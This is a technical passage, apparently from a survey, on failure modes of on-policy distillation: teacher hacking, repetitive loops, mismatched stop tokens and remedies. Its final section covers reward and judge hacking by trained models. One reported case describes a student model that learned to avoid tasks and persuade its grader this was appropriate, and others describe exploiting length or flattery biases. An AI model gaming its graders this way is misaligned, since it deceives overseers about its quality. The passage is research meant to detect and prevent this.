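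The variety of prompts also mattered. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of fixed responses the same but used half as many prompts with two responses each, or a fifth as many with five each. The training loss and the distance to the teacher hardly changed, but the summarising student ended up further from the oracle. The same happened with instructions, but translation showed almost no effect, perhaps because the sentences were already short and similar. Enlarging the dataset by keeping every prompt and writing two or three responses to each brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle.

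A developer without an oracle can look for a warning in the student's distance to the teacher. With fresh text, this distance followed a power law, $D(k) = c\,k^{-a}$, where $k$ is the number of epochs and $c$ and $a$ are constants. With $a = 0.2$, for example, every doubling of the epochs cuts the distance by 13 percent. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. With fixed text, the curve bent away from the line at about the time the student began to move away from the oracle.

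The bend is a useful sign of teacher hacking because detecting it requires only the teacher, but overfitting also bends the curve, and so does a student nearing the limit of its capacity. Tiapkin and colleagues also recognised the bend partly by comparing it with runs on fresh text, and a developer who has only fixed text can't make that comparison.

The experiment also doesn't show that the teacher's flaws caused the damage. All three runs used the same teacher. The students trained on fresh text ended up closer to it than the student trained on fixed text (a distance of about 7, compared with 9), and also closer to the oracle. If closeness to a flawed teacher were harmful in itself, the students trained on fresh text should have done worse. The difference was that the other student saw the same responses 50 times. The result is good evidence against reusing a small set of teacher texts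 for many epochs, but weaker evidence about students exploiting their teachers.

The reassuring results for fresh text also don't carry over easily to current models. The longest outputs were 80 tokens in translation, 128 in summarising and 256 in following instructions, whereas reasoning models write thousands. The short outputs gave a student little room to drift into text unlike its teacher's.

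### Fresh text in larger models

In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran on-policy distillation with 25 pairings of Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The students wrote new responses of up to 2,000 tokens throughout. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose at first in every run but later fell in some. In those runs, the average log-ratio on the student's responses kept improving while accuracy fell. Bao and colleagues read this as a sign that the student was over-optimising the teacher's reward and not simply imitating a weak teacher too closely.

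Bao and colleagues' measurements don't separate these explanations. A student that copies a weak teacher also improves its log-ratio, because the log-ratio measures how well it copies. The clearest declines came with the smallest teacher, which scored 39.8 percent. The largest student reached 77.7 percent with that teacher, so its accuracy could fall a long way before it matched the teacher's. They also recorded the log-ratio on training responses, although they say in their appendix that the evidence should come from a fixed set of prompts.

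*Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Qwen3-4B, to teach Qwen3-1.7B on 904 mathematics problems that the student solved at most 75 percent of the time. The KL divergence to the teacher fell throughout training, but accuracy on AIME 2024 didn't improve. It changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 percentage points in three runs with different random seeds. The same code raised a smaller student's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.6 to 48.2 percent, so a bug is unlikely to be the cause.

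Yang and colleagues suggest that the student's prefixes on hard problems usually contain a mistake, and that the teacher's probabilities then favour continuing from the mistake instead of correcting it. That is plausible, but the accuracy measurements are noisy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and three evaluations of the untrained student gave 46.7, 40.0 and 40.0 percent. The reported KL comes from the 904 training problems, so overfitting to them could also explain the result. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, which would give a p-value of 0.0078 if they were fully independent, but they share a model family and much of the evaluation.

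The clearest evidence that students can become much worse than their teachers comes from runs that collapse into long, repetitive responses. In one run that Cui and colleagues studied, nearly all the student's responses reached the length limit but the teacher's hardly ever did, so copying the teacher can't explain the collapse.

### The argument that reverse KL is unhackable

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", in quotation marks, on the grounds that a student with a low value is likely to behave well by the teacher's standards. This is a careful claim about the teacher's point of view. To conclude that training will make the student better, a developer needs three premises:

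1. A low reverse KL means that the student behaves in ways the teacher finds likely.
2. Training brings the reverse KL down to a low value.
3. What the teacher finds likely is good.

#### Low divergence and likely behaviour

For whole responses, the first premise is a theorem, provided the KL is low enough. Take any kind of response, and let $b$ be the share of the teacher's responses that are of this kind and $a$ the student's share. Then

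$$a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}\;\le\;\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

If the teacher makes a certain mistake in 1 percent of its responses and the KL for whole responses is 0.1, the student can make that mistake in at most about 8 percent of its own responses.

Training software usually logs the average KL per token, which can be tiny even when the student responds much worse than the teacher. If a student always responds the way the teacher does in its worst 1 percent of responses, its reverse KL is log 100, or 4.6. Over 1,000-token responses, that averages 0.0046 per token, much lower than small students usually achieve.

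Another weakness of the per-token objective is that it takes the student's prefixes as given. Suppose that at 20 places in a 2,000-token response, the student picks a token to which it gives twice the probability the teacher does. None of these choices looks alarming, but together they make the prefix about a million times less likely under the teacher than under the student. If the two models then agree on every later token, the average log-ratio for the response is only −0.007, and nearly all of the response scores perfectly even though the teacher would almost never have written it.

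The update does lower the probability of each of the 20 choices, with an advantage of −0.69. The text that follows adds no further penalty for those choices, however bad it is, because the teacher's probabilities there depend on the prefix the student supplied. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, call the extreme form of this "student-induced teacher hacking", in which the student writes text after which the teacher's probabilities match its own, without reasoning any better. Their main example is repetition. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) also notes that the teacher's guidance vanishes on such prefixes.

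Agreement isn't always a bad sign. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (Xin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benign agreement, where the student follows a correct line of reasoning, from degenerate agreement, where the teacher's probabilities follow a corrupted prefix. More than 60 percent of the sampled student responses had at least one long stretch of low KL, but that figure includes both kinds of agreement, so it doesn't show how common exploitation is. Updates from these stretches and the text after them also contributed less to the overall direction of training than updates from the text before them. This suggests that the later scores are less useful, but not that they are harmful.

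#### Whether training gets there

A falling KL isn't the same as a low one, and a student can get worse on the way down. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that a small reverse-KL step towards a better teacher can lower the student's expected reward. Their proof uses three possible responses, and invented numbers show how it works:

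| | Excellent (reward 1) | Mediocre (reward 0.5) | Bad (reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Student | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The teacher is better overall but gives bad responses more often than the student does. Reverse KL pushes the student away from mediocre responses, which it gives far too often by the teacher's standard. The freed probability has to go somewhere. The student almost never writes an excellent response, so the update barely raises its probability, and most of the gain goes to the bad one. Applying the average update from the three-token example, with $\alpha = 1$, gives:

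| Updates | Reverse KL | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

After three updates, the student has covered more than half the distance to the teacher and lost more than half its reward. The formal definition of teacher hacking concerns the long run, and with enough training the student would reach the teacher's 0.63, so this loss doesn't count as teacher hacking. But real training runs stop early, and a small student may never be able to match the teacher.

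When the student can't match the teacher, even a run that converges may settle on a poor policy. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem with a restricted student in which the per-token update converges to an expected reward of 1/3. An update that also credits each choice with its effect on later divergence reaches 2/5.

#### Whether likely text is good text

Thinking Machines' sentence concerns only the teacher's point of view, so it doesn't cover this premise. A teacher can also be good at writing solutions and poor at scoring a student's. In Hong and colleagues' test, the correct solution had the higher teacher likelihood only 35 percent of the time. When Yang and colleagues used teacher likelihood to choose between rewritten versions of a prompt, it had a rank correlation of −0.41 with whether the answer was correct, so this method favoured the worse rewrites.

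*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* directly measures whether a teacher's scores favor correct responses, using a quantity it calls informativeness. It averages the log-ratio over all tokens in each student response, then compares the averages for correct and wrong responses. A positive value means that correct responses have higher averages, so following the teacher's scores should make them more likely. In the paper's experiments with a Qwen3-1.7B-Base student, the most accurate teacher was the least effective, which the paper attributes to its scores being less informative about this student's responses. A teacher's benchmark results are therefore a poor guide to whether its scores favor a student's correct responses.

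### What to measure besides the loss

The training loss can't reveal exploitation, because a student lowers the loss by exploiting its teacher. Cui and colleagues compared a successful run with one that collapsed and found that the loss converged equally smoothly in both.

To rule out overfitting, a developer first needs to measure the student's divergence from the teacher on held-out prompts, using responses newly sampled from the student. Reporting each response's total divergence as well as its per-token average, and plotting divergence by token position, also helps. These measurements distinguish a response with a few bad tokens followed by a long stretch of near-perfect agreement from one that matches the teacher throughout.

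The same checkpoints need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the teacher, such as a verifier or human judgement. Yang and colleagues' runs show how many problems and seeds it takes to measure changes of a few points. The scoring rule also affects the result. In one of their comparisons, an apparent gain of 11.7 percent under a lenient rule for reading off the final answer shrank to 0.8 when they required a properly marked answer.

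Accuracy alone can miss the problem. In Cui and colleagues' collapsed run, accuracy rose from 0.2 to 5.4 percent because the student had started out so poor. The check therefore also has to cover length, repetition and variety. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a run in which the student's entropy rose sharply and then fell to almost zero, and interprets this as the student lowering the reverse KL without learning to reason like the teacher. A student with almost no entropy can have a low reverse KL only on text to which the teacher also assigns high probability, so a sudden drop in entropy is a reason to read the responses.

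A developer can separate exploitation from copying by having the teacher answer the same prompts and comparing its answers with the student's on each of these measures. If the teacher has the same faults about as often, the obvious remedy is a better teacher. If the faults are much more common in the student, the problem is how the teacher scores text it didn't write.

Researchers can check which responses the teacher's scores favor before any training. Cui and colleagues sampled responses from the untrained student, ranked them by average advantage and divided them into ten equal groups. Training will probably make the responses in the top groups more common, whether they are the correct, concise ones or the worst ones.

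On the same fixed set of responses, Cui and colleagues then tracked the gap in the student's log-likelihood between the tenth that the teacher favoured most and the tenth it favoured least. Training widened this gap by 0.07 in the successful run and by about 26 in the collapsed one. The collapsed student had learned the teacher's preferences far more strongly, so a larger gap is an improvement only if the favoured responses are good.

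## Long and repetitive responses that the teacher scores highly

In the clearest cases of a student exploiting its teacher's scores, the student repeats the same few words until it reaches the length limit. A good teacher almost never generates such text itself, but once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, the teacher gives a high probability to the token that continues the pattern.

### Why a loop scores well

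Suppose a response begins with 100 tokens of reasoning, and the teacher gives each of them a probability of 0.3 while the student gives it 0.5. Each token has a log-ratio of −0.51. The student then repeats a phrase for another 900 tokens. The teacher gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.98, so each has a log-ratio of +0.01. The repeated text is worthless, but it greatly improves the response's score per token, raising the average log-ratio from −0.51 to −0.04.

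The token that starts the loop gets a penalty. If the teacher gives it a probability of 0.0001 and the student gives it 0.05, its advantage is −6.2. But it is one token in a thousand, so it lowers the average only from −0.04 to −0.05.

The update doesn't correct the loop either, even though it works on individual tokens rather than on the average. At each position inside the loop, the student assigns a probability of 0.02 to leaving the pattern, and the teacher assigns 0.01. A token that breaks the loop therefore has an advantage of −0.69, and the update makes leaving slightly less likely. If we group all the tokens that break the loop and treat them as one, the expected change is +0.014 to the logit for continuing and −0.014 to the logit for leaving.

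### Teacher-mixed sampling

The repeated phrases that Gu and colleagues saw while training MiniLLM in 2023 were a problem especially for small students. Their remedy, teacher-mixed sampling, draws each token of the training text from a mixture of the two models:

$$\tilde p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \alpha\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 in all their experiments, which is like letting the teacher choose one token in five.

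Suppose the student is about to repeat a ten-token phrase and gives each token a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives each one 0.01. A mixture with weight 0.2 on the teacher and 0.8 on the student gives each token 0.402, which makes the repetition only 11 percent as likely as under the student alone. The benefit is smaller if the teacher's probabilities for the repeated tokens rise partway through the phrase. Mixing no longer helps once the loop is established. If the teacher then gives the next token 0.99 and the student gives it 0.98, the mixture gives it 0.982, slightly more than the student alone.

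The text no longer comes from the student alone, so each token needs a weight to correct for the change. The exact weight is the product of one ratio for each token so far, the student's probability divided by the mixture's. With $\alpha = 0.2$, each ratio can be as high as 1.25, so after 100 tokens the product could reach about 5 billion, or fall close to zero. Gu and colleagues keep only the current token's ratio, which makes the gradient less noisy but no longer exact.

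### The teacher's probabilities inside a loop

Yu and colleagues measured how a Qwen3-8B teacher responds to repetition by a Qwen3-1.7B-Base student. In one response, the student wrote "You are a helpful assistant." again and again. The two models then agreed on the most likely next token every time, and the median KL between them fell to 0.0004.

To test whether repetition itself caused the agreement, they took repeated phrases from real student responses and built prefixes that contained each phrase a different number of times. They then measured both models' probabilities on the same following tokens. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL by a factor of 63 and also lowered the teacher's entropy. This is good evidence that repetition caused the agreement, because only the number of repetitions changed.

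They also cut off looping responses 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. In 93 percent of cases the teacher continued the loop, meaning that at least 80 percent of the eight-token sequences it wrote had already appeared in the last 256 tokens of the student's text. The teacher always wrote its most likely token, so the figure could be lower with ordinary sampling, which would give it more chances to escape the loop.

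On a fixed set of prompts, the share of responses with loops rose from 16.8 to 48.4 percent during training. One mathematics response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Fu and colleagues saw the same kind of agreement with a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student and an OpenThinker3-7B teacher, so it isn't limited to one pair of models.

### A successful run and a collapsed one

Cui and colleagues compared a run that worked with one that collapsed. The first was the run with the JustRL-1.5B teacher from the coverage experiment. The second used Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not gone through SFT, as the student. Each run lasted 100 rounds, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per round. The table shows how the models answered AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, with a length limit of 16,384 tokens for the first pair and 8,192 for the second.

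| | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Reached the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

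The collapsed student was still far from its teacher, although its loss had converged smoothly. A rise from 2.1 to 99.4 percent requires a whole-response reverse KL of at least 3.8, by the inequality that limits how much more often a student can show a behaviour than its teacher does. Averaged over 8,160 tokens, that minimum is less than 0.0005 per token.

Cui and colleagues saw the problem before training, when they ranked the untrained students' responses by average advantage. In the successful pair, the higher-ranked groups had more correct responses and lengths closer to the teacher's. In the other pair, even the top group had almost no correct responses, and the higher groups were longer, more repetitive and more likely to reach the length limit. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the teacher with Qwen3-8B or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a stronger teacher didn't solve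 the problem.

Some of the top-ranked responses were nonsense from the start. When asked how long a woman's walk to a coffee shop takes, the untrained student wrote "T 10" more than 2,000 times. In another response, it wrote the string ".slfwith" 2,155 times and then stopped before the limit. The untrained student rarely produced such responses, but training made long and repetitive text much more common. The trained student's responses also had high likelihood under the untrained student, which suggests that training amplified existing behaviour.

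### How the collapse speeds up

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, found that responses can suddenly become long and repetitive. They followed three student-teacher pairs, with Qwen2.5-Math students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and two 7-billion-parameter teachers. Accuracy improved at first. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all responses began to reach the length limit, and the share with severe repetition jumped from almost zero to between 30 and 60 percent. Accuracy on held-out problems fell at about the same time. A response counted as repetitive if its last 10,000 characters could be compressed to less than a tenth of their size.

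The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. Repeated tokens had higher advantages than other tokens throughout training, but at first there were too few of them to matter. As the student repeats itself more often, repeated tokens make up more of each batch, and the updates further increase repetition. After the collapse, about 30 percent of tokens were repetitive, and their average advantage was 4 to 9 times that of the rest. Based on these figures, they would account for 63 to 79 percent of the total advantage.

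This explanation accounts better for why a student stays in a loop than for why it enters one, and an experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that the explanation is incomplete. They trained the same student on different subsets of the tokens in its responses and tested it on nine sets of mathematics problems.

| Tokens used for training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
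| None (untrained student) | 6.9% | 13,465 |
| All | 6.9% | 22,395 |
| The 60% on which the models agreed most | 7.2% | 12,702 |
| The 20% on which they disagreed most | 14.6% | 29,655 |

Loops consist mostly of tokens on which the models agree. At least for this pair of models, rewarding those tokens doesn't seem to be enough to lengthen responses, because responses in the third row are slightly shorter than those in the first. Responses became longest when training left out most of the tokens on which the models agreed. The lengthening here therefore seems to come mainly from penalties on tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, which may include the token that ends the response.

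### Two ways to stop

A language model ends a response by writing a special stop token. Base models usually learn one that marks the end of a document, while chat models learn another that marks the end of a turn. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, show that this difference can make a student almost unable to end its responses.

Suppose the student has finished its answer and gives its own stop token a probability of 0.8. The teacher would also stop here, but it gives a probability of 0.9 to a different stop token and only 0.001 to the student's. When the student writes its stop token, that token gets an advantage of log(0.001/0.8), or −6.7, even though both models give most of their probability to ending the response. Training then makes that token less likely. The teacher's stop token never gets a reward, because the student never writes it.

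Yang and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, the pair that collapsed in Cui and colleagues' experiment. During training, the probability that the student gave its own stop token at the end of its responses fell from about 0.8 to almost zero. It gave the teacher's stop token a probability of about $10^{-11}$. The student often reached the correct answer early and then repeated itself for the rest of the response.

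Allowing either token to end a response made almost no difference, because the student still didn't write the teacher's stop token. The most direct fix that worked was to treat the two tokens as one action and add their probabilities. In the example, the teacher then gives stopping a probability of 0.901 and the student 0.8, so the advantage becomes +0.12. With this change, response lengths stayed much closer to the teacher's. Two other fixes worked about as well. One moves the teacher's stopping probability onto the student's stop token, and the other also removes every other stop token from the student's vocabulary during sampling.

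Combining the stop tokens also helped with pairs of Llama and Gemma models. The Gemma models officially have the same set of stop tokens, but the student and teacher had learned to use different ones. A developer therefore has to check the probabilities rather than just compare the models' configuration files.

Fu and colleagues found a related problem with special tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the loss raised their student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4 to 40.7. Most of that gain came from solving five more problems on AIME 2024, so its size is uncertain. When the student also trained on household tasks, the gain in mathematics was only 1.8 points.

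Missing stop tokens and loops are probably parts of the same failure. A student that no longer produces a stop token keeps writing after it has answered. It then tends to repeat itself, and the teacher's probabilities don't discourage this. This would also explain why 99.4 percent of responses in the collapsed run reached the length limit but only 38 percent were severely repetitive.

Mismatched stop tokens can't explain every case, though. Yang and colleagues also trained students from several stages in the development of K2-Horizon-7B. The student from the end of pretraining learned the teacher's stop token, but later in the run its responses grew longer again and it became less likely to stop.

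### Why fresh student text doesn't prevent this

Fresh student text was safe in the oracle experiment, where responses were short and the students and teachers had learned how to end them from the same oracle's text. The collapsed students wrote thousands of tokens, and some had never seen text from a model like their teacher. Fresh sampling doesn't prevent loops, because a student that has started to repeat itself will keep doing so in every new batch.

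### Masking unfinished responses

The simplest remedy is to give no weight to responses that reach the length limit. Cui and colleagues set the loss for these responses to zero and changed nothing else. The student's responses first grew longer, as before, but then recovered. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics competitions.

| Teacher | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
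| Qwen3-4B | 10.16 | 13.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.41 | 10.92 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.49 | 13.07 |

The gain was 3.08 points with the smallest teacher but only 0.51 with Qwen3-8B, where accuracy fell on two of the competitions. With the Qwen3-4B teacher, the student had to generate every response, but masking left only about 10 percent of them contributing to the loss. The mask also discards long responses that would have ended with a correct answer, which could be a serious drawback on hard problems.

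Masking only stops the updates that might strengthen loops and doesn't penalise the loops themselves, so the recovery suggests that those updates contributed to the problem. It's harder to tell which tokens in the unfinished responses were responsible, because the mask removes the reasoning and the repetition together.

### Starting from a student that has been through SFT

Cui and colleagues also started from a version of Qwen3-1.7B that had already had SFT. This student never collapsed and reached an average of 16.38, compared with 10.16 for the base student with the same Qwen3-4B teacher. It rarely produced the bad responses that scored well, so training had fewer of them to amplify. SFT on a chat model's responses would also teach a base student the right stop token, which may be a large part of the benefit.

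The SFT student was already better at mathematics when on-policy distillation began, so the 6.22-point difference doesn't isolate SFT's effect on training stability. SFT also doesn't guarantee stability. Luo and colleagues trained their students with SFT on about 33,000 solutions before on-policy distillation, and responses still suddenly grew longer. Those solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 rather than the 7-billion-parameter teachers that later scored the students, so the students may not have learned to write enough like their teachers.

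### Adding good solutions throughout training

Luo and colleagues keep some SFT in the mix during on-policy distillation. For each prompt, their method, Stable-OPD, combines the student's own responses with one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. The loss also includes the familiar penalty for drifting away from a reference model:

$$L = L_{\text{on-policy}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

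The correct solutions ensure that every batch contains complete responses, no matter how poor the student's own responses are. The penalty slows sudden changes in the student.

With a DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, ordinary on-policy distillation averaged 28.0 percent on six benchmarks. The penalty alone raised this to 29.7, and adding the solutions raised it to 35.7, so most of the gain came from the solutions. This fits with the collapse in Cui and colleagues' experiment, which occurred despite a weak penalty of the same kind.

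The solutions also give the student more to learn from, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from greater stability. But the gain can't all come from SFT. With OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher, Stable-OPD reached 36.1 percent, compared with 28.9 for ordinary on-policy distillation and 31.9 for SFT on all 46,000 solutions. The 7-billion-parameter student gained less, reaching 47.6 percent, compared with 43.8 for ordinary on-policy distillation and 44.1 for SFT. In the runs Luo and colleagues plotted, Stable-OPD prevented the sudden collapse, although length and repetition still rose gradually near the end of one run.

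### Limiting the scores a student can learn from

A trust region restricts training to places where the developer has reason to trust the signal. In the method of Xing and colleagues, the software decides at random whether to trust the teacher's score for each token the student writes. The probability of trusting it is

$$P_{\text{trust}}(y_t) = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\ 1\right)$$

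If the score passes, the student gets the usual update. Otherwise, the student trains on a forward KL over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at that position.

This rule can keep a student from entering a loop but doesn't help it leave one. The token that starts the loop in the earlier example has a probability of 0.0001 under the teacher and 0.05 under the student, so its score passes only 0.2 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the forward KL raises the probability of what the teacher would have written instead. A token inside the loop has a probability of 0.99 under the teacher and 0.98 under the student, so its score always passes.

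The same replacement could help when the student and teacher use different stop tokens. The student's stop token would usually fail the test, and the forward KL would raise the probability of the teacher's stop token.

The teacher's openings in this method can take up the whole response at first and shrink to nothing by the end of training. Adding them raised the student's average mathematics score from 49.0 to 49.9. Ordinary on-policy distillation didn't collapse in this setting, so the method's gains are little evidence of how well it would prevent one.

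The forward KL has to be limited to the tokens that fail the test. When Xing and colleagues applied it to every token, the student's average fell to 1.4. They attribute the drop to bias in estimating the full forward KL from 64 tokens, which builds up when it affects every update.

Yu and colleagues tested TIDE on a teacher and student for which ordinary on-policy distillation had failed. TIDE ignores tokens on which the two models roughly agree. Where the student gives a token too much probability, TIDE replaces the advantage $A$ with $2(e^{A/2}-1)$, which can't fall below −2, so −0.51 becomes −0.45 and −6.2 becomes −1.9. Where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, TIDE raises their probabilities directly, even if the student never writes them.

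TIDE raised the student's average accuracy from 6.9 to 20.3 percent and cut its average length from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. The share of responses without a properly marked final answer fell from 65.5 to 5.4 percent. Raising the teacher's likely tokens had the larger effect on length. Alone, it brought the average down to about 13,900 tokens, while the limited penalty alone left it at 23,600. This fits the idea that the student was missing the teacher's stop token, although Yu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. With another teacher-student pair, whose models already wrote alike, TIDE was only 1.0 point better than ordinary on-policy distillation.

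Fu and colleagues compute the top-k reverse KL over the teacher's most likely tokens instead of the student's. They also use top-p sampling, which restricts the student to a small set of its most likely tokens at each step. This keeps it from drawing a very unlikely token that leads to text the teacher can't score reliably.

In the mathematics experiment, their student averaged 41.7 with this method, compared with 36.4 with ordinary on-policy distillation. Leaving out special tokens gave an average only one point lower than this method's. When the student trained on mathematics and household tasks together, its mathematics average rose from 34.8 to 41.7, and leaving out special tokens explained much less of the improvement. Comparing more tokens makes the signal depend less on the one the student wrote, but inside an established loop the student and teacher still distribute nearly all the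 probability the same way.

### Ending responses early

A developer can also stop generating a response once it no longer provides a useful signal. During training, Xin and colleagues' method, KAT, averages the reverse KL over a sliding window of recent tokens. If the average stays below a threshold for enough windows in a row, KAT ends the response and discards everything from the start of the first such window. The threshold is updated during training based on how low the KL fell in other recent responses. KAT ignores the beginning of each response, where the KL often drops quickly while the teacher's scores are still useful.

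With a Qwen3-8B teacher and two smaller Qwen3 students, KAT cut the average training response by 60 percent, from 1,480 tokens to 596. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.27 to 31.08. KAT also did better than stopping at random points or after a fixed 1,024 tokens, so the KL seems to carry some information about where to stop.

The small gain in accuracy matters less than the reduction in compute. KAT can't distinguish a loop from a correct solution on which the two models agree, so it cuts both. Ending a response early also doesn't teach the student to write a stop token, so the shorter training responses don't show that the trained student would stop sooner on its own.

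## How students exploit a teacher that grades

Suppose a grader adds half a point per hundred words to a response's true quality. A 200-word response of quality 7 gets a grade of 8, and a 500-word response of quality 6 gets 8.5. If the student writes both, GRPO gives the worse response an advantage of +1 and the better one −1.

Suppose a teacher's grade is the response's quality plus one point for every 200 words. The error grows as the student learns to write longer responses, so a 2,000-word response of quality 3 would get 13. Capping the grade at 10 doesn't help much, because a 1,000-word response of quality 5 and a 600-word response of quality 7 would both get 10.

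Training a student on a teacher's grades does not limit it to text the teacher would write, whereas training it on the teacher's token probabilities pushes it toward an exact copy of the teacher.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a reward model of 6 billion parameters standing in for human judges. Its choices between pairs of responses served to train smaller reward models, which then graded the students. The small model's reward kept rising during training, while the large model's reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained student and its starting point, the large model's reward followed

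$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the runs. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the reward is $\beta d$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the reward peaks at 1.8 when the KL is about 20. By a KL of 148, the student is no better than when it started.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. The student's size mattered little, as students with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between the two rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate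 reward model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with language-model graders in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The gold grader, which measures quality but never supplies the reward, was gpt-oss-120b. The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then used them to grade students. When these graders gave a score without reasoning first, most students eventually got a perfect 9 from them, while the gold grader's scores for the students fell. With larger graders, the gold grader's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

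One student trained with a grader that reasoned before scoring learned to avoid the task and persuade the grader that this was appropriate. The researchers discovered this when they read its responses. Until then, reasoning graders had seemed to prevent exploitation, because their students' gold scores kept rising. The same student also beat a Gemini model about 90 percent of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, so a second language model used to check for a grader's flaw can share it.

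Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this difficulty. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 students on grade-school problems, using graders that were given the student's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter student's results on 200 held-out problems before training and after 150 steps.

| Grader | Answers the grader accepts | Answers that are correct |
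|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

From the start, every grader accepted more answers than were correct, and training widened the gap. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the final sum. Within each model family, the larger grader did better, but graders of similar size differed a lot.

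The large falls in accuracy are better evidence against the graders than the student's failure to improve, because rewarding the student for correct answers didn't produce a detectable gain either. For a student with 1.5 billion parameters, however, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, and no grader produced a comparable lasting gain.

### Biases that students learn to use

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report the closest real counterpart to the length example in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B student on medical questions, using a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and a rubric for each prompt. Three frontier models then compared the trained student's responses with the untrained student's. They preferred the trained student on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained student on 78.4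 percent when they judged without it.

The trained student's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. They were much longer and contained more false claims. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted content. The grader applied the rubric fairly well here, and the bias towards length came from the rubric.

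When a developer removes the reward for length, a student can adopt a more confident tone instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-3.2-3B student on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for each token. Responses became shorter, but the student expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. In four runs per setting, neither the added confidence nor the drop in accuracy appeared without the penalty. The student's multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that benchmark would have considered the penalty a success.

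Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied other biases by adding them to the reward one at a time. A Qwen3-4B student received its ordinary rubric grade plus 0.5 whenever a response had the chosen feature. The features were particular words, a particular format, praise for the response itself, and good wishes to the reader, the closest of the four to flattery. The student learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The table gives the student's scores on separate tests of instruction following and health advice. A dash marks a setting where the student never found the bonus or one that the tests didn't cover.

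| Training | Instruction following | Health advice |
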